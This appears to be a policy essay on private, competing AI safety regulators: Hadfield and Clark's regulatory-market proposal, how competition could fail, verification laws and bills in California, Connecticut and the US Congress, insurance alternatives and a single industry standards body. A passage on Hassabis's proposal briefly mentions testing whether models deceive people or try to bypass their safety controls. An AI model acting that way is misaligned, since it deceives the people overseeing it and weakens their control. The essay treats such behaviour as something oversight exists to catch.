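# Why competition among private AI regulators might fail, and which rules could keep it alive

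## What a regulatory market is and why it depends on competition

In a regulatory market, a government sets the results that an industry must achieve, licenses private organisations to oversee the industry, and requires each company to buy oversight from one of them. These private regulators may be businesses or non-profits, and they compete for clients. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, set out the general idea in a 2017 book on law in the global economy. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed such a market for artificial intelligence. The paper first circulated as a preprint in December 2019, when Jack Clark worked at OpenAI. He has since moved to Anthropic, a developer that the scheme would presumably cover. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) revised the proposal for the law journal *Jurimetrics*.

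Annual car inspection in Britain roughly resembles a regulatory market. The government decides what counts as roadworthy, authorises private garages to test for it, and makes drivers buy a test from a garage of their choice. In a regulatory market, the government would set an acceptable accident rate, and each garage would also have to work out which tests keep its customers' cars below that rate.

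Hadfield and Clark want private organisations in this role because they think the existing options are inadequate. Legislators and agencies cannot turn legal goals into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. Industry standards bodies have the engineers, but they end up settling political questions, such as how to measure bias in an automated decision, without being accountable to voters. In a regulatory market, the government still makes the political decisions, and private regulators work out the technical requirements for carrying them out.

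### The contract and the licence

A regulatory market relies on a contract and a licence. The developer, the company that builds the AI system, signs a contract with the private regulator it has chosen and agrees to follow that regulator's rules and submit to its tests and monitoring. The government authorises the regulator to collect fines or impose requirements. The government also issues the regulator's licence, and an applicant must show that its methods produce the outcome the government has set. That outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.

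The government keeps checking a private regulator after licensing it. Hadfield and Clark suggest that it could track accidents and work out how much a particular regulator contributes to any excess, or check random samples of transactions from the banks under one regulator for money laundering. If a regulator fails these checks, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

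In this scheme, an outside organisation, not the developer, chooses how to achieve the required outcome and answers to the government for the result. Older "performance-based" regulation also sets an outcome, but it lets the regulated company choose the method.

Hadfield and Clark give the example of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find out how a malicious user could do harm with it. Suppose the government wants to lower the risk that someone uses a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, to make a biological weapon. It announces when it expects to license red-teaming firms and sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one. It then appoints a group of experts to judge applicants against the general principle that a firm's work must warrant "high confidence" that the model would not help non-state actors produce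 certain toxins, even under state-of-the-art attack. The experts decide what "high confidence" means, assess the first applicants, and re-examine the licensees, quite often at first. Hadfield and Clark expect the principle to acquire more detailed requirements or specific metrics over time. They think that non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for developers, could raise money and grow into the role.

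A regulator could also hold licences from several countries, each with its own required outcome. A developer could then satisfy several governments through one contract.

### What private regulators compete on

Developers would compare private regulators on cost and efficiency. For example, two firms might both hold licences to oversee self-driving cars. One sends inspectors and needs six weeks for a review. The other has built software that reads the cars' driving logs overnight and flags risky behaviour. The second firm saves developers time and money, so they switch to it, and the first has to find a better method or shrink.

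Neither firm may offer a lower standard of safety. Hadfield and Clark say that private regulators do not compete on how far they achieve public goals, because the licence already sets the level they must meet.

A regulatory market depends on private regulators fearing that they will lose clients. Hadfield and Clark want a market because they expect it to draw investors and engineers into building oversight tools, which they think governments are bad at. A private regulator whose clients cannot leave has little reason to spend money on such tools. It can charge what it likes and do only what its licence demands. The government would then in effect have hired a contractor to do ordinary inspection for a profit, and would have lost its reason for choosing a market.

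Competition also makes the government's threat to revoke a regulator's licence more credible. When developers may not operate without a regulator and only one exists, revoking its licence would stop the developers too. If four or five others are ready to take its clients, the government can revoke the licence without that result. Hadfield and Clark therefore include a competitive market, enough business for several regulators and easy switching among the conditions that make the threat realistic. They also expect rival regulators to watch one another and expose cheating. Finally, they hope governments will have less supervising to do, since a government might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, though this assumes an industry with far more companies than regulators.

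A regulator that is afraid of losing a developer as a client may go easy on that developer. If several regulators do this, they start a race to the bottom, competing for business by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and propose that the government monitor regulators, which could lose their licences. Monitoring works better for some risks than for others. Car accidents happen often enough for a government to tell which regulator's clients crash too much. But until a bioweapon attack happens, there are no failures to count, so the government has to rely on the expert group's opinion of whether a red-teaming firm is achieving the outcome in its licence.

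Hadfield and Clark draw warnings from two earlier failures, and fault the government's supervision in both. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were legally shielded from liability for errors in their ratings. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration had far too little money to supervise a system in which Boeing did much of its own certification.

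### Four ways competition could fail

Clark and Hadfield named four ways competition among private regulators could fail, and the 2026 article repeats the list almost word for word. Each version is one paragraph long and gives no evidence of how likely any of the failures is, though both express some confidence that good market design can deal with them.

There may be too few AI developers to sustain competition among private regulators. A regulator has fixed costs for staff, computing and test methods, and the number of clients it needs to cover them is its break-even scale. Hadfield and Clark think a competitive market would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must also be at risk of losing some.

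One regulator may win too much of the business, even when there is enough for several. Economists call this market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of the trade. A town may have enough shoppers for four supermarkets, but one chain could still win so many of them that the other three close. The survivor can then raise its prices and leave its shelves poorly stocked.

Developers may also find it too hard to change regulators. The switching cost is whatever a developer loses in money, time or access by moving from one regulator to another. Patients with a long illness face a similar problem, and stay with a doctor they do not much like because a new one would have to go through their whole history and repeat many of the tests. In the preprint, Clark and Hadfield called switching "the threat that keeps competitive pressure on regulators". They suggested rules on data sharing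 and on data portability, which would let a developer carry its records to the next regulator. The 2026 article still calls for rules to reduce switching costs but no longer gives data portability and sharing as an example.

Lastly, the regulators may collude, meaning they reach an understanding not to compete. Two petrol stations on the same road can settle into charging the same high price without their owners ever speaking. Private regulators could do the same with fees, or could avoid pursuing each other's clients. Collusion differs from capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the developer it oversees, because colluding regulators overcharge developers rather than favour them.

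### How far the model has reached law

American legislators have adopted parts of the model. They usually use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a private body that a government approves to assess AI developers or systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) and AB 1405 (discussed in a law-firm briefing on Mondaq) on 9 September 2026. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in spring 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that criticises how these laws and bills arrange payment. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, but it is not yet law.

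| Measure | Must developers buy oversight? | Who chooses the verifier? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may pay, at market rates and never according to the result |
| Connecticut pilot (law) | The law works by inducement: certification helps a company in court | Typically the developer | Typically the developer |
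| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, for the very largest developers | The developer, from among licensed IVOs | The IVO provisions name no payer; AI Frontiers expects the developer to pay |

California's SB 813 creates a class of approved AI verifiers but does not require anyone to use them. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risk, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation on grounds such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. The statute does not list the safety record of the systems an IVO has assessed among these grounds, and it sets no level of safety for those systems to reach. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, by contrast, a private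 regulator keeps or loses its licence based on outcomes.

The incentive for developers is also modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The lawyers writing on Mondaq find that phrase unclear and suggest that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An early draft, among the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered developers more. Under that draft, the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. In an injury lawsuit, a certificate from one of them would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to rebut. A later draft would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed both the commission and provisions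 for state-written safety standards. The legislature passed the bill in this thinner form, although the AI Frontiers essay describes SB 813 as a liability shield that failed to pass. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presents it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January.

Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029 nobody in California may offer or conduct an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law without first registering with the agency. An auditor may not take a job where a financial or business interest would impair its objectivity, may not review its own earlier work, and may not assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the client within the previous 12 months. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, argued that industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.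 The audits themselves remain voluntary, so developers can still choose to assess their own systems instead.

That may change. On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the agency's deadline for publishing its IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The order also asks the agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing IVO staff inside frontier developers and having IVOs verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. These measures would come much closer to the oversight Hadfield and Clark describe, particularly if California made them compulsory.

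Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers (IVOs). Their certification would help a company in court but not shield it entirely. Five is the bottom of the range Hadfield and Clark had in mind for a whole industry. Under the cap, a sixth firm would have to wait for a place even if it had a better method.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest of these measures to a true regulatory market because it would create demand by law. Large frontier developers would have to hire an independent third party each year to audit whether they follow their own published safety framework, and could not tie the auditor's pay to the result. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO to assess whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough.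 Few developers would meet those thresholds, so IVOs would have few potential clients. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so that the developer could not hold back a bad report. A developer that failed to retain an IVO would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The government would define the outcome as "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning precautions good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Licence applicants would propose the methods, as in Hadfield and Clark's model. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of that outcome, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The Under Secretary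 would also have to revoke the licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. This second ground is an addition to Hadfield and Clark's model, which relies on competition to keep methods up to date. It would give an IVO with no rivals a reason to invest in its methods, but only enough to satisfy an official that they were not out of date.

Like the credit rating system, the bill would protect private assessors from lawsuits, a feature Hadfield and Clark criticise. Licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. But the Under Secretary would supervise the IVOs, whereas the rating agencies had no formal supervisor when they had their legal protection.

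The bill would also stop states from placing new duties on developers in third-party auditing, independent verification, transparency about catastrophic risk and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of the state laws the bill targets. SB 813 would probably survive because it puts no duty on developers, so a verifier could hold a credential under it alongside a federal licence.

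The timing of the federal duty may matter as much to competition as its content. The bill orders a yearly government report on the state of the IVO market, but the duty could take effect before a market forms. Developers already above the threshold would have one year to retain an IVO after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take on a client. If no second applicant had qualified by the deadline, every developer under the duty would have to hire the same IVO.

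## Three views on whether private regulators should compete

Hadfield and Clark would consider the market a failure if a single IVO served every developer. Many others who want outside oversight of AI would disagree. Some think regulators shouldn't compete for developers' fees at all, and would require developers to buy insurance instead. Others would have one organisation test every frontier model, so that no developer could choose its own examiner.

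### Keeping competition alive by design

Hadfield and Clark start by observing that companies are spending billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools for governing it. A market would let venture capitalists back several oversight methods at once, which is useful when nobody knows which ones will work. They think public agencies rarely take that kind of financial risk, even when they have the right engineers.

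They also expect a market to attract people who already understand the technology. An engineer who has spent years building self-driving cars may know better than any official how to keep them safe, and could leave to start a private regulator. Founders like this could make money by solving problems that developers and government agencies would rather ignore, so they would have a reason to look for them.

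Fathom, the non-profit that backed California's SB 813, puts more weight on how quickly testing methods go out of date. Philanthropists fund it, and it takes no money from AI developers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, welcomed the FRONTIER Act, saying that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so legislators should not try to write perfect rules and freeze them in place. He wants verifiers to compete on how they test while the government holds all of them to one public standard. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman describe several IVOs competing for licences to verify the same claim, such as that a model is safe for children or does not encourage self-harm.

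The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a voluntary version, which he calls "private governance" and likens to bank supervision. According to AI Frontiers, Fathom turned his idea into model legislation. Developers would opt in to oversight by a private body, which would confirm that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their systems. The government could authorise any number of these bodies, which would compete on cost and on how they check compliance. Since joining is optional, developers could also give up the legal protection and go without a private regulator if every body became too strict or too expensive.

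The FRONTIER Act would not give the largest developers that way out. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects the bill to lead former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from national AI safety institutes to found IVOs. Each IVO would build a track record, and King thinks no developer would want to hire one known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charged more than the others. He relies on the Department of Commerce to take away the licences of IVOs that do biased or shoddy work.

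In King's account, developers punish regulators for being slow or expensive, and the government punishes them for being lenient. Most versions of the first view divide the work this way. They rely heavily on the government, because a developer has no commercial reason to leave a regulator that is too easy on it.

Rival regulators could do some of that work, and Hadfield and Clark expect them to expose one another's cheating. They have a motive, because a regulator that cheats takes business from them, and they may sometimes have evidence. If a developer leaves one regulator just after a dispute over a dangerous flaw, the old regulator knows what it asked the developer to fix and can ask why the new one was satisfied. It would know much less about developers it had never served, and confidentiality clauses could stop it from sharing what it did know.

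Officials could also compare the regulators' results, and would have several sources of data and expertise instead of one. But with five frontier developers and five regulators, officials would have as many organisations to supervise as before and would also have to oversee the market, so they would not get the lighter workload that Hadfield and Clark hope for.

King proposes changing the FRONTIER Act so that a developer must retain an IVO if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold, instead of both. Under the current rule, a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and still not be covered. King wants to close this gap in safety coverage, but the change could also bring the IVOs a few more clients.

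Some supporters of private verification don't insist on a market. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* lists whether to have "a single IVO or a competitive marketplace" among the open questions.

### Seven regulators and three countries

Hadfield and Clark's main answer to the shortage of clients is a global market. More countries would mean more business, which could support more regulators and make a monopoly less likely. In their example, governments want facial recognition systems to work about equally well for different demographic groups. Seven private regulators offer to check this, using three different methods, and each country licenses the ones it trusts.

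| Regulators | How they check | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Audit the data used to train the system | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Run statistical tests on samples of the system's work | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| 7 | Ask human panels, like juries, to judge test cases | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

Japan does not trust the juries, and the United Arab Emirates does not think checking the training data in advance is enough. Canada accepts all three methods. Each country can also set its own demographic targets, which its licensed regulators must apply.

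A company then picks a regulator based on where it wants to sell. Company X hires Regulator 1 and can operate in Canada and Japan. It may have to meet different targets in each, but it never has to prepare for statistical tests or a jury. Company Y hires Regulator 4 and can operate in all three countries. Company Z likes the jury method and hires Regulator 7, so it can't operate in Japan. If Japan is worth the expense, Z can also hire Regulator 6.

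The companies avoid much of the cost of dealing with several national systems, and the countries don't have to agree on common rules. Hadfield and Clark think this matters most for the United States and China, which could each license only the regulators that met its own goals. Poorer countries could benefit from the money regulators spend to win licences in richer ones, or rely on the richer countries' oversight.

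The example also shows how national licensing can narrow competition. A company that sells only in Canada has seven regulators to choose from. If it adds Japan, it has six. If it wants all three countries under one contract, it has three, and all of them use the same method. Suppose a fourth country licensed only Regulators 1 and 4. A company selling in all four countries would then have to hire Regulator 4 or pay for two regulators. Regulator 4 could come to dominate the global business because it held one more licence than Regulators 5 and 6, even if it were no better or cheaper.

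Frontier developers are likely to want access to many countries, so this narrowing would affect them more than it would a small facial recognition company. A global market helps most when each country has its own developers, because a new country doesn't always bring regulators new clients. If Canada and Japan both require oversight of the same five frontier developers, the regulators still have five developers to compete for, although they may be able to charge each of them for more work.

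### Putting insurers' money at risk

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues against letting developers pick and pay the IVOs that verify them, because this gives IVOs a financial reason to be lenient, however expert they are.

Suppose an IVO has three clients of equal size and finds a serious weakness in one client's safety framework. If it insists on an expensive fix, the client may leave at the end of the contract, and the IVO would lose a third of its income. If it doesn't insist, it keeps the income and will probably suffer no loss unless something goes badly wrong. A rule against tying fees to results, like the one in California's AB 1405, does not solve this problem, because the developer can pay the same fee for a good or bad report and then decline to renew the contract after a bad one.

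Small verifiers are especially exposed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many of today's assessors as small organisations that can easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate. It suggests a pooled fund, so that an assessor's income would not depend on the goodwill of any one developer.

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer has to judge how dangerous a developer's systems are before setting a price, so it does much of the assessing that an IVO would do. But it also promises to pay if the developer becomes liable for harm, so a careless assessment can cost the insurer capital.

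Suppose an insurer offers a developer $1 billion of cover for a year. It estimates a 1 per cent chance of having to pay the whole sum, which makes its expected loss $10 million, and charges a premium of $12 million. If the true chance is 3 per cent, the expected loss is $30 million and the insurer loses $18 million a year on average, whereas an IVO that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

The developer would also gain a reason to invite a strict inspection, so long as it expected to do well. If it can show the insurer that a new safeguard cuts the chance of a full payout from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, its premium should fall by around $20 million.

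This arrangement keeps competition, since developers could still shop around and insurers would try to undercut one another. But an insurer that won a client by underestimating the danger could expect to lose money on the contract. AI Frontiers argues that the fault in the IVO model is that competing IVOs do not bear the losses from their own errors.

Supporters of insuring AI often cite fire insurance as a precedent. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, America's first mutual fire insurer. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, the company encouraged people to build in brick, spread advice on preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment. But a fire insurer can learn from many policyholders and frequent small losses, while an insurer of frontier AI would have few policyholders and no record of the disasters that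 worry people most.

A market for AI insurance has begun to form. A post from the Institute for Law & AI names several start-ups that help insurers price AI risk or offer dedicated cover, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where the post's author works. The author also raises the possibility that insurers might protect their clients from liability through legal manoeuvres instead of reducing harm. An insurer saves the same amount whether it prevents an accident or defeats the victim's claim in court.

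Catastrophes are harder still. In the example above, an attack that did $100 billion of damage would cost the insurer $1 billion, the same as an accident that did $1 billion of damage, so the insurer has no financial reason to care about the difference. Insurers also depend on most of their clients not claiming at once, but developers may suffer losses together if their systems share a weakness.

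Two proposals would bring in more money for such cases. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn a high yield but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Governments could make this cover compulsory. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb, modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents. A backstop would make cover easier to obtain, but taxpayers would bear the worst part of the risk and insurers would have less reason to worry about it.

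CSIS recommends licensing IVOs as well, so insurance need not replace private regulators. Insurers lack the data on past losses that they need to set prices, and a good verifier could supply some of it. Hadfield and Freedman expect insurers to charge verified developers less, but add that insurers cannot price AI risk until governments make clear who is liable for what. An insurer that relied on an IVO's report to set its premium would want the report to be accurate, and could refuse to recognise an IVO that was repeatedly wrong. The developer might still pay the IVO, but it would gain much less from a lenient verdict.

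### One body for the whole industry

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for a single American standards body to test frontier models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Most of its money would probably come from the industry.

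The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and could include checks for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safety controls. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

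Hadfield and Clark want competition to solve the problem of outdated methods, whereas Hassabis would have the standards body revise its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter to begin with, and drop those that had become too easy. The body would consult developers on the first tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

Speed is a large part of the appeal. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. Barbara Kellerman's *AI* quotes a summary of Hassabis's case by Sebastian Mallaby, who thinks the main point is that self-regulation offers the best chance of getting a well-funded and technically skilled safety team without waiting years. Testing frontier models takes a lot of computing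 power and specialists whom the developers also want to hire. Five competing regulators would have to bid for the same people and each build much of the same equipment.

A single body would also have less reason to fear upsetting a developer, because the developer could not take its business to a rival. It would put every model through the same tests, which would make the results easier to compare. Hassabis suggests that it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. A private regulator in a competitive market would struggle to do that, because if its rivals did not also call for a slowdown, its clients would have a strong reason to switch to them.

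Demis Hassabis's proposal for a FINRA for AI has powerful supporters. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all proposed bodies that would set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to systems they judged too dangerous. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

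Such broad agreement among developers is a reason for some caution, because they would supply most of the body's money and much of its early technical advice. They may sincerely want strong oversight, but they would also benefit from thresholds and tests that suited companies like theirs.

FINRA is only a partial precedent. It was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Brokers that belonged to both organisations had answered to two private regulators, and the merger left them with one. American securities regulation therefore moved towards a single private body. Hadfield and Freedman note that FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so a shortage of clients can hardly explain the move.

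The number of member firms affects a regulator's independence. FINRA has thousands of members, so few brokers could do much damage by threatening to withhold their fees. A similar body for frontier AI might have five or six members, each paying a large share of the budget. A compulsory levy would stop them from withholding money, but the body would still depend on a few companies for staff, information and access to models.

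Hadfield and Freedman also cite FINRA in support of IVOs, along with ICANN, which coordinates internet names. They use both to show that private expertise works best with government backing. But neither organisation competes with other private regulators for clients, so the examples support their case for partnership with government better than their case for a market.

Others would prefer a public body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that assumes a new industry of private assessors. It argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. A public body can also fall short, however. The same framework would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate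 each model before release, but would let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default.

Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The newsletter itself warns against schemes with too few gatekeepers. It argues that if a city licensed only three firms to inspect bridges and each appointment took nine months, the delay would work much like a ban on building. The FRONTIER Act, which would use private regulators, was still in committee in mid-September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

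The proposals partly overlap. Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to encourage outside auditors to help with assessments. King, who supports competing IVOs, wants Congress to fund CAISI generously so it can give them shared measurement methods. A government could combine these ideas by having one public body set the tests and assign private firms to carry them out. The firms would still compete, but for the public body's approval, and a developer could not dismiss a firm for being strict.

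### Where the views part

Much of the dispute is about whether the market is large enough for several regulators. Hadfield and Clark think a global market could support several, at least for some kinds of AI. If the few frontier developers can support only one, there will be a single regulator even if nobody wanted that. Governments would then do better to plan for one, with the supervision a monopoly needs, than to be left with whichever regulator remains after competition fails.

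Even in a large enough market, one regulator might gather most of the licences, data and experienced staff, and become too important for the government to shut down. Supporters of competition would try to prevent this, by limiting market share if necessary. Hassabis's plan accepts a monopoly from the start and relies on oversight of the body that holds it.

The first two camps disagree more sharply about how easy it should be for developers to change regulators. Hadfield and Clark want it to be easy. AI Frontiers argues that verifiers are under pressure to be lenient because developers choose them, and easier switching would presumably add to that pressure. A portability rule could therefore repair the market or damage it, depending on why developers leave.

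Collusion raises a similar difficulty. It would defeat the purpose of having a market, but competing regulators might reasonably want to share tests and knowledge, as people who favour a single body want. A government would have to let regulators warn each other about a dangerous model but stop them from agreeing on what to charge for testing it.

The deepest disagreement is over whether competition raises or lowers standards. Hadfield and Clark trust licensing to set a minimum standard that no regulator can profitably fall below, while AI Frontiers expects regulators to fall below it whenever a client's fees are at stake and the result is hard to measure. Companies have hired and paid their own auditors and credit rating agencies for decades, much as AI developers would pay their regulators, and researchers have been able to study how often those firms were lenient with their clients.

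## Can a handful of developers support several regulators?

A private regulator has to pay for much of its work before it signs a client. It needs biologists, security researchers and machine-learning engineers, computing power for tests, secure offices, and a method good enough to win a licence. It also has to employ these people year-round. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give an IVO seven days to report that an earlier finding no longer holds, and 72 hours to alert the government to an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO couldn't meet those deadlines with staff it hired for a few weeks a year.

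### Break-even scale

Costs like these are fixed, meaning that they hardly change with the number of clients. Each client helps to cover them through its margin, which is the fee it pays less the extra cost of serving it. Dividing a regulator's fixed cost by its margin per client gives its break-even scale. The whole market then has room for at most this many regulators, rounded down:

**regulators ≤ (developers × margin per client) ÷ fixed cost of one regulator**

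In a hypothetical market with six developers, each regulator has fixed costs of $30 million a year and earns a margin of $10 million a year from each client. A regulator needs three clients to break even, so the market can support two regulators with three clients each.

If one developer switches regulators, the regulator it leaves has $20 million of margin against $30 million of costs, and closes unless somebody covers the loss. Its two remaining clients then have to move to the other regulator, which ends up with all six developers and a profit of $30 million a year. A newcomer would have to win three of the six at about the same time to break even, and the monopolist could halve its margins to keep its clients and still cover its costs.

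Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of developers leaving to keep regulators efficient. With so few developers, a single departure can put a regulator out of business and leave the industry with only one. A developer that foresees this may put up with a slow regulator to avoid creating a monopoly. Another may ask for more lenient treatment, pointing out that its regulator would not survive losing its business.

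A regulator with only two clients could stay open by raising its fee by $5 million, to $15 million per client. Developers could easily afford the increase. It is roughly 0.15 per cent of the $3.3 billion or so that a company just meeting the bill's spending threshold would spend on AI each year. At $15 million each, six developers could pay for three regulators with two clients apiece, if they wanted to.

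It's less clear that the developers would want to support several regulators. All six benefit from having a second regulator, but the two that stay with the smaller one would pay for it, and each could save money by joining the larger one. Higher fees also don't make the smaller regulator less dependent on its clients. If three regulators share six developers equally, each regulator loses half its income when one client leaves, whatever the fee.

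Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) encounter the same problem when they discuss auditors' independence in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. If all clients pay the same, an auditor needs at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and ten to keep each down to 10 per cent. Six developers are too few even if one regulator serves them all. The paper suggests that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also do other work.

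### How many sellers it takes to lower prices

The calculation so far assumes that a regulator's margin doesn't depend on how many rivals it has. Margins usually fall when rivals arrive, so a market may have room for fewer sellers than the simple division suggests. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss measured this effect in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991), a study of 202 isolated local markets, mostly small towns in the western United States. They compared the numbers of doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers in each market with its population.

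Their method rests on the idea that a town needs twice as many people to support two doctors as to support one, if neither doctor lowers prices when the second opens a practice. If the two compete and their margins fall, the town needs more than twice as many.

A town needed about 880 people to support one doctor and about 3,500 to support two, which doubled the population needed per doctor to about 1,750. Three doctors needed about 5,800 people, or around 1,900 each, and the fourth and fifth changed the number per doctor little. For pharmacists, the third seller also raised the population needed per seller considerably. But two plumbers needed only slightly more than twice the population that one did.

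Bresnahan and Reiss also collected tyre prices, which were lower in towns with three to five dealers than in towns with one or two, and lower still in cities with many dealers. Across the five trades, most of the change in sellers' behaviour came with the second and third sellers.

In the invented market, competition between the two regulators might push the margin down from $10 million to $8 million. Each regulator would then need four clients, so six developers could support only one. Three regulators, the number at which Bresnahan and Reiss found most of the benefit of competition, would need nine developers at a $10 million margin and twelve at $8 million.

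A town dentist has hundreds of patients and barely notices when one leaves. AI regulators would have only a handful of developers to serve, so their market would be more fragile than any in the study. The study's findings on market size and prices support the hope that a few regulators would be enough to keep fees down. But it didn't examine whether a third dentist made the others more careful, so it doesn't show whether competition would make regulators more rigorous.

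### How many developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

The bill requires a company to retain an IVO only if it has passed the thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Affiliated companies' revenue and spending count towards both totals, so an AI laboratory with little revenue of its own could qualify through a rich parent.

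No official list of these companies exists, but the signatories of September's White House accord are a good place to start. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon also train models of their own. A rough estimate from what is publicly known about these eight looks like this:

| Company | Likely to be covered? | Reason |
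|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta | Yes | Both exceed the two financial thresholds many times over and train very large models |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Each earns more than $5 billion a year and spends heavily on training |
| SpaceXAI | Probably | SpaceX's revenue counts towards the total, and large data centres are expensive |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Possibly | Both have the money, so the answer depends on the size of their own models |
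| Nvidia | Possibly | It has the revenue, but it mainly sells chips, and its own models may be too small |

That makes five probable clients and eight at the upper end. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba or ByteDance might add one or two, if their models are big enough and they do enough US business for the law to cover them. With the invented costs used earlier, five developers would support one regulator and eight would support two.

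The number of clients could grow as more companies pass $10 billion of spending. But the Under Secretary of Commerce, who would run the scheme, would have to review the thresholds every two years and could only raise them, even if the market had too few clients. A yearly government report on the IVO market would cover the number of licensed firms, their capacity and any barriers to entry, but any response would have to come from Congress.

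### The evaluators that exist now

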